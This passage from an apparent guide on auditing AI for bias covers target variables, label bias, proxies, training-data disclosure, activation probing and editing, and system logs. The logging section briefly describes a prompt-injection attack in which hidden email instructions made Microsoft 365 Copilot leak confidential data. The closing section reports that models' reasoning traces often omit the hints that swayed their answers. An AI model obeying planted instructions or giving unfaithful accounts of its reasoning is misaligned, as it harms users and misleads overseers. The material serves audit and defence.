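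The hospital could have found the disparity without the manufacturer's help by comparing scores with its own records of illness, but it would have had to think of that comparison. If it had checked the score against cost, as the industry did, the score would have passed. The hospital would have known what to compare, and what to ask the manufacturer to change, if it had known the target variable, which takes one line to document.

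### Fair on cost, unfair on need

An example with invented numbers shows why a better model would not have helped. Two groups of 100 patients have the same illnesses, but patients in group B get less care for each condition, so each condition costs $1,500 a year instead of the $2,000 it costs in group A.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
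|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 30 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

Suppose a model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more, which is 30 patients from group A and 10 from group B. The predictions are perfectly calibrated on cost, since patients predicted to cost $6,000 do cost $6,000 in both groups. But at that predicted cost, patients in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four.

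If three or more conditions count as needing help, 30 patients in each group need it. The true positive rate for need is 100% in group A and 33% in group B. More training data cannot close this gap, because the predictions are already perfect. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions and kept the same 40 places, it would take all 20 patients with four conditions and half of the 40 patients with three. If it chose that half by lot, each group would get about 20 places.

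Employers also choose a prediction target when they decide what a "good employee" is. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a target that depends on how far people live from work, as punctuality would. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further away, that target puts them at a disadvantage even if they do better in other respects.

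### Labels, and the people in the data

The labels (the values recorded for each past case) can be bad even when the prediction target is sensible. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from biased labels with the harm from having too few people from a group. They deliberately damaged the training data in seven public datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays, and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They measured the gap in true positive rates between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

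Removing the entire disadvantaged group from the training data made the gap significantly wider in only two of eight comparisons, and narrower in one. Changing labels usually did more harm. In one income dataset, the gap between men and women was initially 8 percentage points. It grew to 21 points when the researchers removed every woman, and also when they kept the women but relabelled a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners. When they relabelled all of those high earners, the gap reached 55 points.

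A likely reason is that the inputs predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn from one and work for the other. That would not hold for a disease with different symptoms in men and women, so a hospital should still ask whether the data include patients like its own. The experiments also assume that the original labels are correct, which may not be true of real data. Even so, a provider's assurance that its data are "representative" is little evidence of fairness. The deployer also needs to know who or what produced the labels and from which records, such as the billing codes Epic used to label sepsis.

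Adding more people from a group to the training data may not help if their labels are biased. When the researchers flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons if they left the group out. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are only weak evidence for leaving a group out. They better support fixing the labels before collecting more data.

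### Proxies and leaks among the inputs

Even if a provider truthfully reports that race or sex is not an input, a model may still be able to infer it from text. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) showed this for gender, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The study used a standard OpenAI model to turn the CVs, essays, reference letters and transcripts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), leaving out gender and other explicit demographic fields. A simple model could still tell men from women using the embeddings, with an AUC of 99.6%.

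The researchers then added a known bias to the labels, raising men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same amount. To measure the effect, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. Their formula for the average difference between the scores that a model gives the two versions is

bias = bias with correct labels + 2*b* × *q*,

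where *q* is how much more likely the male version looks to belong to a man, judging by the embeddings. If the embeddings held no information about gender, *q* would be 0 and the model could not pass on the bias. Here *q* was 0.91. With correct labels, the model favoured women by 0.64 points, so a bias of *b* = 1 would give the male version an advantage of about −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.2 points. The biases they measured in the trained models broadly followed the formula.

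The 0.64-point bias arose even though the labels were, for the experiment's purposes, correct. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some information that matters for admission and correlates with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. They offer this as another possible explanation for why an internal Amazon hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is biased past hiring decisions. The two causes look the same from outside, but biased decisions require new labels, while missing information requires better inputs. Someone with the development records could investigate which cause was responsible.

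A deployer can look for proxies by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the system's inputs. This requires the list of inputs and the deployer's own records, including the attribute, but not the provider's data. The closer the AUC is to 1, the better the inputs predict the attribute. Ceccon and colleagues ran this test on their datasets and found that biased labels did the most damage where the AUC was above 0.9. In the two datasets where it was below 0.7, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap between the groups, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the errors over both. Strong proxies are therefore most worrying when there is also reason to doubt the labels. They do not prove discrimination on their own, since an input can correlate with age and still be medically relevant.

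Removing proxies from text is difficult. Isley and colleagues report that redacting gendered words often leaves traces of gender in the embeddings. They had more success replacing the embeddings with a language model's scores for each applicant on hundreds of specific criteria, such as past coursework and work experience. This reduced the disparities between men and women and improved the measured quality of the admitted class.

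An input leaks the outcome if staff record it because the outcome has happened or is suspected, as with the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model. Such an input looks like an excellent predictor in historical data, but when staff need a warning, it is either missing or reflects what they already know. The provider's tests will miss the leak if they use the same kind of records. To find it, a deployer needs to know when each input enters the record and when the system calculates its score.

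### Test results, datasheets and model cards

A provider's full test results include the tests that went badly, which a deployer can repeat first on its own cases. The deployer can also learn from them what the provider counted as success. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the care-management score and nine other widely used algorithms of its kind, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. A good result for the score would have been misleading, because testing how well it predicts cost cannot reveal that cost is the wrong target.

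Most deployers see only summaries of these records. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which give standard information about a dataset, such as why it was collected, whom it covers, how it was labeled and which uses it suits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which describe a finished model's intended uses, test results (ideally for each group) and known limits. Some vendors publish similar documents called FactSheets.

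A summary is useful if it names the target, the source of the labels and the main inputs. A model card for the care-management score might have stated accurately that the score predicts next year's cost, does not use race and is well calibrated for Black and White patients. A careful reader could have questioned the choice of cost as the target, but the card would have had no figures on illness unless the manufacturer had thought to test for it. A deployer also cannot use a summary to count errors for a group that the provider did not examine.

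Many models lack even a summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card and that the cards varied widely in content. Large companies are also inconsistent. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

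### What providers disclose about language models

Deployers that use tools built on large language models usually know very little about the training data. The best measure of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025 against 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop probably comes from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and others had become stricter.

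Training data was among the weakest areas. The table shows the share of indicators that each company met.

| Company | How it acquired the data (12 indicators) | Properties of the data (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
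| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The properties are the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could recreate it. At least 11 of the 13 companies did not disclose the mix of languages, which an employer might want to know if its applicants write in several languages. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all five properties and still sell its models.

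Test results were easier to find but hard to check. Twelve companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, a deployer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

New laws have since led developers to publish more about their training data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data in 12 categories. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a short summary that touches on each category, and Anthropic with a more structured document. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.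 The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, included 80 of these summaries at its latest count, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that, as of August, most providers had said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. None had named the websites they crawled themselves, although the official template calls for them.

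Even a fully completed summary would leave out most of what a bias audit needs. Blankvoort and colleagues explain that the summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection. The template covers the sources of the data and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. It does not cover the instructions human raters followed when judging the model's answers, or how the model performs for different groups.

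Choosing a model with downloadable weights does not solve this problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. One exception outside that group is Apertus, a Swiss public model released with its weights, data and training code. Its summary got an A and an A+ from the Lab.

A deployer can still ask about the later stages of development. The firm that turned a general model into a recruiting tool knows which examples it used for any further training and how it chose their labels. If a university trains its own scoring model on embeddings from a language model it bought, as in the admissions study, the labels are the university's own past decisions, so it can check them for bias without asking anyone.

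## Inspecting the model's weights and activations

A deployer that has studied the training data may suspect that a model relies on a proxy for race or sex. If the deployer also has the model, it can check by reading the weights of a simple model or by running experiments on a large neural network.

### Models that a person can read

Many risk and credit scores are linear models, which add up weighted inputs. A logistic regression, like Epic's first sepsis score, then turns the total into a probability. If a hospital found a weight of 0.7 on "antibiotic ordered" (an invented figure), it would know that an order roughly doubles the model's estimated odds of sepsis, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a loan officer can follow one applicant's path and see whether a question about postcode changed the outcome. Many commercial scores, though, combine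 hundreds of trees, too many to follow by hand.

A weight doesn't show how much an input mattered for a particular person. Feature attribution methods estimate this by dividing a score among the inputs. One common method uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of input *i* is the average over all possible orders:

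φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, *n* is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Revealing an input replaces its average with its actual value, which always moves the expected score by the same amount, so

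φᵢ = weight × (value − average value).

Suppose a bank uses this invented formula:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments − 10 × postcode default rate,

where income is in thousands of dollars and the default rate is the percentage of past borrowers in the postcode who did not repay.

| Input | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
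| Income | +2 | 60 | 55 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 0 | +30 |
| Postcode default rate | −10 | 4 | 9 | −50 |

The average applicant scores 550 and this one scores 520. If the bank lends to people who score at least 540, it turns this applicant down because of the postcode. Someone with the same income and payment record in an average postcode would score 570 and get the loan.

The same arithmetic explains gaps between groups. If the postcode default rate averages 3% for group A and 7% for group B, postcodes put group B 40 points behind. If group B's average income is also $10,000 lower, income adds another 20 points. The bank could cancel the postcode's contribution, but it would still have a 20-point gap and have to decide whether income is a fair reason for it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports the same problem in real hiring data.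 Using attributions to correct scores narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups but did not close it, because the inputs that measured merit were also partly proxies.

Attributions can mislead, especially when inputs are correlated. A deployer that can read the weights can check an explanation against the model's calculations.

### Finding a protected attribute in a neural network

A language model that screens CVs has billions of weights, and no single weight represents race or postcode. Auditors therefore look at the activations. At each layer, the network turns a text into a list of numbers, *h*, often thousands of entries long. To test whether *h* contains information about gender, an auditor runs many CVs through the model, saves *h* for each, and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict gender from it. The probe learns one weight for each entry of *h*,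 and these weights together form a direction, *w*. If the probe also predicts gender accurately for new CVs, the layer contains information about gender in a form that later layers could easily use.

The auditor can then remove that direction. With *w* scaled to length 1, the edit is

*h′* = *h* − (*w·h*)*w*.

The term *w·h*, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how far *h* lies along the gender direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations and *w* = (0.6, 0.8). A CV with a woman's name gives *h* = (2, 1), and the same CV with a man's name gives *h* = (0.2, −1.4). Then *w·h* is 2 for the first CV and −1 for the second. Subtracting 2*w* from the first *h* and −1*w* from the second turns both into (0.8, −0.6), so later layers process the two CVs identically.

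Real activations never line up so neatly, so the auditor has to run the rest of the model from *h′* and check how the decisions change. If the gap in decisions between men and women closes, and removing a random direction doesn't close it, the model was probably using the information.

### A hiring test with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this idea to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real CVs from IT workers, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with identical CVs. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

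With short prompts, the racial gap was under 2 percentage points in all four open models (those whose weights anyone can download). Karvonen and Marks then kept the same anti-bias instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

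Gaps reached 12 points across the tests, and whenever a bias appeared it favoured Black and female candidates. The bias was about as large without the diversity statements from Meta's careers page. Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the researchers asked the closed models to give reasons before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' reasons never mentioned race or gender.

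*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports even worse results for anti-bias prompts, from tests of two small models on invented applicants. The hiring bias score of Google's Gemma 2B more than doubled when the model was told not to discriminate, and the model rejected every applicant when told that fairness was "very important".

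Editing the activations worked much better. Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, which is simpler than training a probe. They used a separate set of artificial prompts for this, so the CVs were a test of whether the directions carried over to new material. Plain removal worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They therefore moved every case to the midpoint between the two groups:

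*h′* = *h* − (*w·h* − *b*)*w*,

where *b* is halfway between the groups' average values of *w·h*. In the two-activation example *b* is 0.5, and both CVs become (1.1, −0.2). They made this edit at every layer and for every word. The gap usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

The edit also helped when the CV gave no name. In one test, the only clue to race was an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and editing out the race direction greatly reduced the gap. An employer that only deletes names would leave such clues in place, and models are good at using them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether 18 models could infer ethnicity from anonymised CVs that still contained cultural details. They scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on a scale where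 1 is perfect, mostly by relying on the languages a candidate spoke.

### How well the finding has held up

Later studies support the claim that many language models favour women when they screen CVs, though by smaller margins. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found this bias in five of seven models, with gaps of 3 to 5 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. Only one model favoured White-sounding names. The direction of the bias had reversed between model generations, so an employer can't assume that an audit of an older model applies to a newer one.

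The direction of gender bias may also depend on the job advertisement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested models on hiring in Japan, notes that many reports found a preference for women, but that in one study ChatGPT repeated the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) makes the more basic objection that an audit's design can matter more than the bias it is meant to measure. When models ranked four candidates at a time, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest of twelve demographic effects was 0.049. In hiring, any penalty for Black-sounding names was at most about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. Karvonen and Marks showed the models one CV at a time, so list order can't explain their result. But they also found that the gap appears or disappears depending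 on the wording of the prompt, which supports the same objection, so an employer should test the prompt it actually uses.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can find information about race that has no effect on the model's decision. Two 2026 studies of models with equal outcomes show why it matters whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reused the 111 CVs with three smaller models and found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender. They also compared activations on sentences from self-described experts and beginners to find a direction that represents expertise. Candidates' scores along this direction varied with race and gender, even though hiring rates didn't differ significantly. Pushing activations along the direction changed decisions. Gemma-2-2B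 accepted 50% of candidates normally, 75% after a push towards expertise and 25% after a push away from it. But the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. This suggests that a direction can explain little about how a model normally decides, even if pushing activations along it changes the model's decisions.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers that does not represent the Bank's views, tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer and then almost vanished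 in the last one. When the researchers added that difference back in at certain middle layers, the model refused nearly all of the White-name applications it had approved. Shifting the activations the opposite way had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are not enough, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. At the layers they modified, the natural difference between names from different racial groups was about 1% of the size of the activations. They had to multiply it by up to 40 to flip nearly every decision, which meant adding a change about 40% as large as the activations. No real application would produce a change that large. A control using differences between names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions, but those differences were also smaller to begin with.

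A bank that found such a signal would have good reason to test more prompts and more kinds of applicant, since Karvonen and Marks showed that a model can look fair until the prompt changes. The signal alone wouldn't be evidence that the model had treated anyone unfairly. Ideally, the bank could use the internals to predict which models will become biased in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks tried this and saw a suggestive pattern, but they had too few models to be sure. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

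Strong activity does not prove that neurons influence a model's output. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. One group of its neurons, linked to Asian countries and languages, was consistently active, but altering it corrected fewer mistakes than altering less active neurons linked to explicit racial terms.

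All of these methods require the auditor to choose an attribute in advance. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into thousands of features for researchers to try to interpret, could in principle remove that limit. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports a feature in Google's Gemma-2 models that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration", an association that a hospital would want to know about. But the overall results were mixed, and Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature with this method in the same model where adding the race difference had flipped decisions. For now, a deployer shouldn't be reassured when a sparse autoencoder finds no sign of bias.

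### What editing leaves behind, and what it costs

Removing one direction from a model's activations removes only what a linear probe can read along that direction. The same information may lie along other directions, or in combinations of activations that no linear probe can detect. To check whether it remains, an auditor has to train a new probe on the edited activations.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested whether probes could still recover the original gender from Llama-2-7B's activations after edits meant to switch it. A probe recovered it 78% of the time before any edit, and fresh probes recovered it 89% to 99% of the time after three standard edits. The edits probably made the original gender easier to detect because they pushed men's and women's activations in opposite directions, which leaves a trace of its own. The paper's new method lowered the recovery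 rate to 63%, but it also damaged other information. Probes identified a person's profession 49.5% of the time, down from 56.2%.

Leftover information matters less if the decisions are equal, which was Karvonen and Marks's only goal. Their edit also had side effects, and the table shows its effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and on the share of candidates each model accepted.

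| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Accepted with short prompt, before → after | Accepted with realistic prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

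Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. If an edit closes a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower group's rate, the overall acceptance rate rises by 6 points. Here it rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. An employer would have to adjust for that or interview many more people. The study has no data on how well candidates would have done in the job, so it can't show whether the edited models choose better or worse.

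An edit may also stop working when the prompt changes. Nguyen and Tan looked for a "race subspace", a set of several hundred directions rather than one, and cut Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57% by giving all applicants the average value within it. The subspace they found for university admissions also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over better to new prompts, but they used larger models and a different method, and nobody yet knows which difference explains the better results.

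Each additional kind of bias needs its own direction and examples. For dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 7,000 pairs of sentences in African American and standard English to extract the direction, and another 1,000 pairs to tune how strongly to apply it. Some attributes should be kept, such as a patient's sex when a surgical risk score would be less accurate without it.

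### Downloading the model

Every experiment on activations described above used a model with open weights. A deployer that runs such a model on its own or rented machines has full internal access without asking anybody. It can save activations, train probes, edit directions and keep a fixed version for as long as it likes. With a closed model, the deployer depends on the provider to run these tests or to arrange protected access for outsiders to run them.

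Even with access to the weights, deployers usually can't see the training data. Cen and Alur note that this is typical of white-box access, which tends to cover the weights, the training procedure and the source code. A bank could therefore measure whether, and how much, a downloaded model responds to applicants' names, but it usually couldn't find out whether the cause was biased labels, missing groups or something else in the data.

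In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs consider this use a security risk, and their report also has some of the best recent evidence of how much companies rely on downloaded models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

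A Hugging Face report counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models worldwide in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Downloads overstate the number of users because one company's automated systems can download the same model thousands of times.

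None of this shows that deployers are inspecting the models they download. The committees found that companies chose these models for their cost, performance and ease of customisation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the models' uses as customer service, coding and taking inventory, which are very different from deciding who gets a loan or an operation. The figures are therefore not evidence that banks and hospitals now have full access to the systems behind such decisions.

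Companies that use open weights also have less help when they find a problem. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so they have no contract under which to ask a developer how it chose a model's training data. A deployer that buys a finished product may not know which model it contains. The House committees warn that anyone can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An employer should ask its vendor for the exact name and version of the base model. Even then, test results from the public version may not apply to the vendor's product, because further training can change how the model treats applicants.

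Running these tests before building a model into a larger system can help deployers avoid a slow replacement later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months.

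## Inspecting the running system: prompts, reasoning, logs and updates

A hiring tool built on a language model can fail because of faults outside the model. The software that reads CVs may drop half a page, or a database that the model uses may be out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that evaluating the model alone misses faults in data collection and in the connections between a system's parts. To find these faults, a deployer needs logs of each step's inputs and outputs.

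### One application, step by step

Suppose a hospital buys a tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs. The vendor's software extracts the text of each CV and removes personal details such as marital status. It adds a system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) and retrieves the job description and the hospital's hiring rules. It then sends everything to a model that another company runs.

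While working on the application, the model writes a reasoning trace. It also makes a tool call, a request to another program, to look up the applicant in the register of nurses. It returns a score out of 100 with a short explanation. The vendor's filters check the explanation for forbidden content, the software compares the score with the hospital's threshold of 60, and a recruiter makes the decision.

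Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, so that investigators can see what each one contributed. For the hospital's tool, that would mean:

| Step | What the log must hold | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | Original file, extracted text, software version | Hospital (file), vendor (the rest) |
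| System prompt | Full text, version, date | Vendor |
| Retrieved documents | The passages supplied, and the version of each document | Vendor |
| Model call | Exact request and reply, model version, settings that control randomness | Vendor, and the model company for a limited time |
| Reasoning trace | The text, and whether it is complete or a summary | Model company, and the vendor if the interface returns it |
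| Tool calls | Each query, reply and error message | Vendor |
| Filters | The answer before and after, the rule applied, filter version | Vendor, model company |
| Threshold | Score, threshold in force, result | Vendor, hospital |
| Human decision | What the recruiter saw, the decision, any override | Hospital |

The tool gives a nurse with ten years' experience 41 points, and the hospital turns her down. She complains that she meets every requirement, so the hospital and the vendor work backwards through the logs.

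The recruiter saw the score and the words "licence not confirmed", and accepted the rejection. The threshold was correctly set at 60, and the filters had changed nothing. The trace mentions a missing licence, which points to the tool call. The log of that call shows a search of the register for the nurse's current surname and the reply "no match". She had registered under a different surname, before she married. Her CV gave both names, but the cleaning step had deleted the earlier one along with her marital status, so the model received only her current surname.

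To confirm the cause, the vendor restores the surname, keeps everything else the same and runs the application again. The vendor has to do this more than once, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the University of California San Diego's health system that answered the same questions about patients' records several times. Its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but on whether a note showed that the patient had already been discharged, it gave at least one conflicting answer for 36.6% of patients. If the nurse passes in 1 of 20 runs with the cleaned text and in 18 of 20 with the surname restored, the deletion is almost certainly the cause.

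The vendor presumably removed marital details to prevent discrimination, but the removal mainly harms women who have changed their names. The vendor held the two log entries that settled this case, and the hospital can find other victims by searching the same logs for "no match" replies and checking those applicants by hand. It could not do this with its own records, which contain only the CV, the score and the decision.

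Logs should also include the exact text the model received, including text that a person would not notice. In 2025, researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. An applicant could hide similar instructions in a CV. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories on the Copilot attack left out the information needed to pinpoint why it worked. They would want the email as the system read it, the intermediate prompts, the traces and the records of later changes to Microsoft's defences.

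### What logs have revealed in hospitals

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard log for medical AI with nine fields for each use of a model: a header, the model's version, the user, the patient or case, the inputs, internal material such as traces and retrieved documents, the outputs, the eventual outcome, and feedback from users. Hospitals can add outcomes and feedback later, and a record exists even if the model crashes before it answers.

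The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog for a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, and collected 223,840 records from 212 admissions. The records revealed a fault that bedside staff could not have seen. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, and the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk. A doctor might therefore have been reassured by a score that fell only because the patient had not been tested recently.

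The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor. But their evaluation had excluded moments when a blood pressure or lactate value was missing, which is when the data go stale. The fault was visible in the logs, but explaining why earlier tests had missed it required the development records.

Bern's staff ran the model on the hospital's own machines. Mount Sinai in New York had less control over its system, an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, but could still log 2.9 million predictions. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evenings accounted for only 0.07% of predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures. The logs also recorded the department, which suggested a reason for the error. Women's health made up 42% of evening appointments and 6%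 of the rest, so the model was probably calibrated to a different kind of patient.

### Gaps in the logs

Without any help from the vendor, a hospital can record calls to a model at a gateway, a point in its own network that the calls pass through. This works less well for a tool that runs on the vendor's servers, like the one that screened the nurse, because the gateway would record only the CV going out and the score coming back.

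Other records may disappear before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If an applicant complains after three months, the model company's copy would be gone, so the vendor or the deployer has to keep its own. European rules set a six-month minimum for some logs, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the rules don't specify fields for tool calls or memory writes. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually and nobody notices until later.

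Keeping every log indefinitely is also a problem, because the logs would fill up with CVs and medical details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes re-identify people even after an organisation has replaced their names with codes, and that a deployer may be unable to monitor some of what users supply to a model. MedLog reduces the privacy risk by allowing a log to point to a patient's record instead of copying it, and by storing detailed traces only for a sample of cases or for a period after a major update.

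In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) recommend starting from the questions an auditor will ask and logging what is needed to answer them. They worked with a federal agency that used machine learning to extract key details from environmental permits. Operators wanted to track the model's average confidence for each type of detail over time, and legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. Version numbers, timestamps, completion states, confidence values and users' corrections met both needs. For a hiring tool, the questions would include which applicants failed an automatic check and whether the check was right.

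### Reasoning traces as evidence of bias

The trace helped in the nurse's case because it mentioned the missing licence, but traces are much less reliable for finding bias. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give plausible explanations that left out what had swayed their answers. *Small Changes, Big Impact* cites that work to warn that a model's written reasoning can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its cause.

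Researchers have since measured how often this happens by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), earlier studies found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, and found that the rate depended on the model's architecture, its training and the type of hint. A deployer therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

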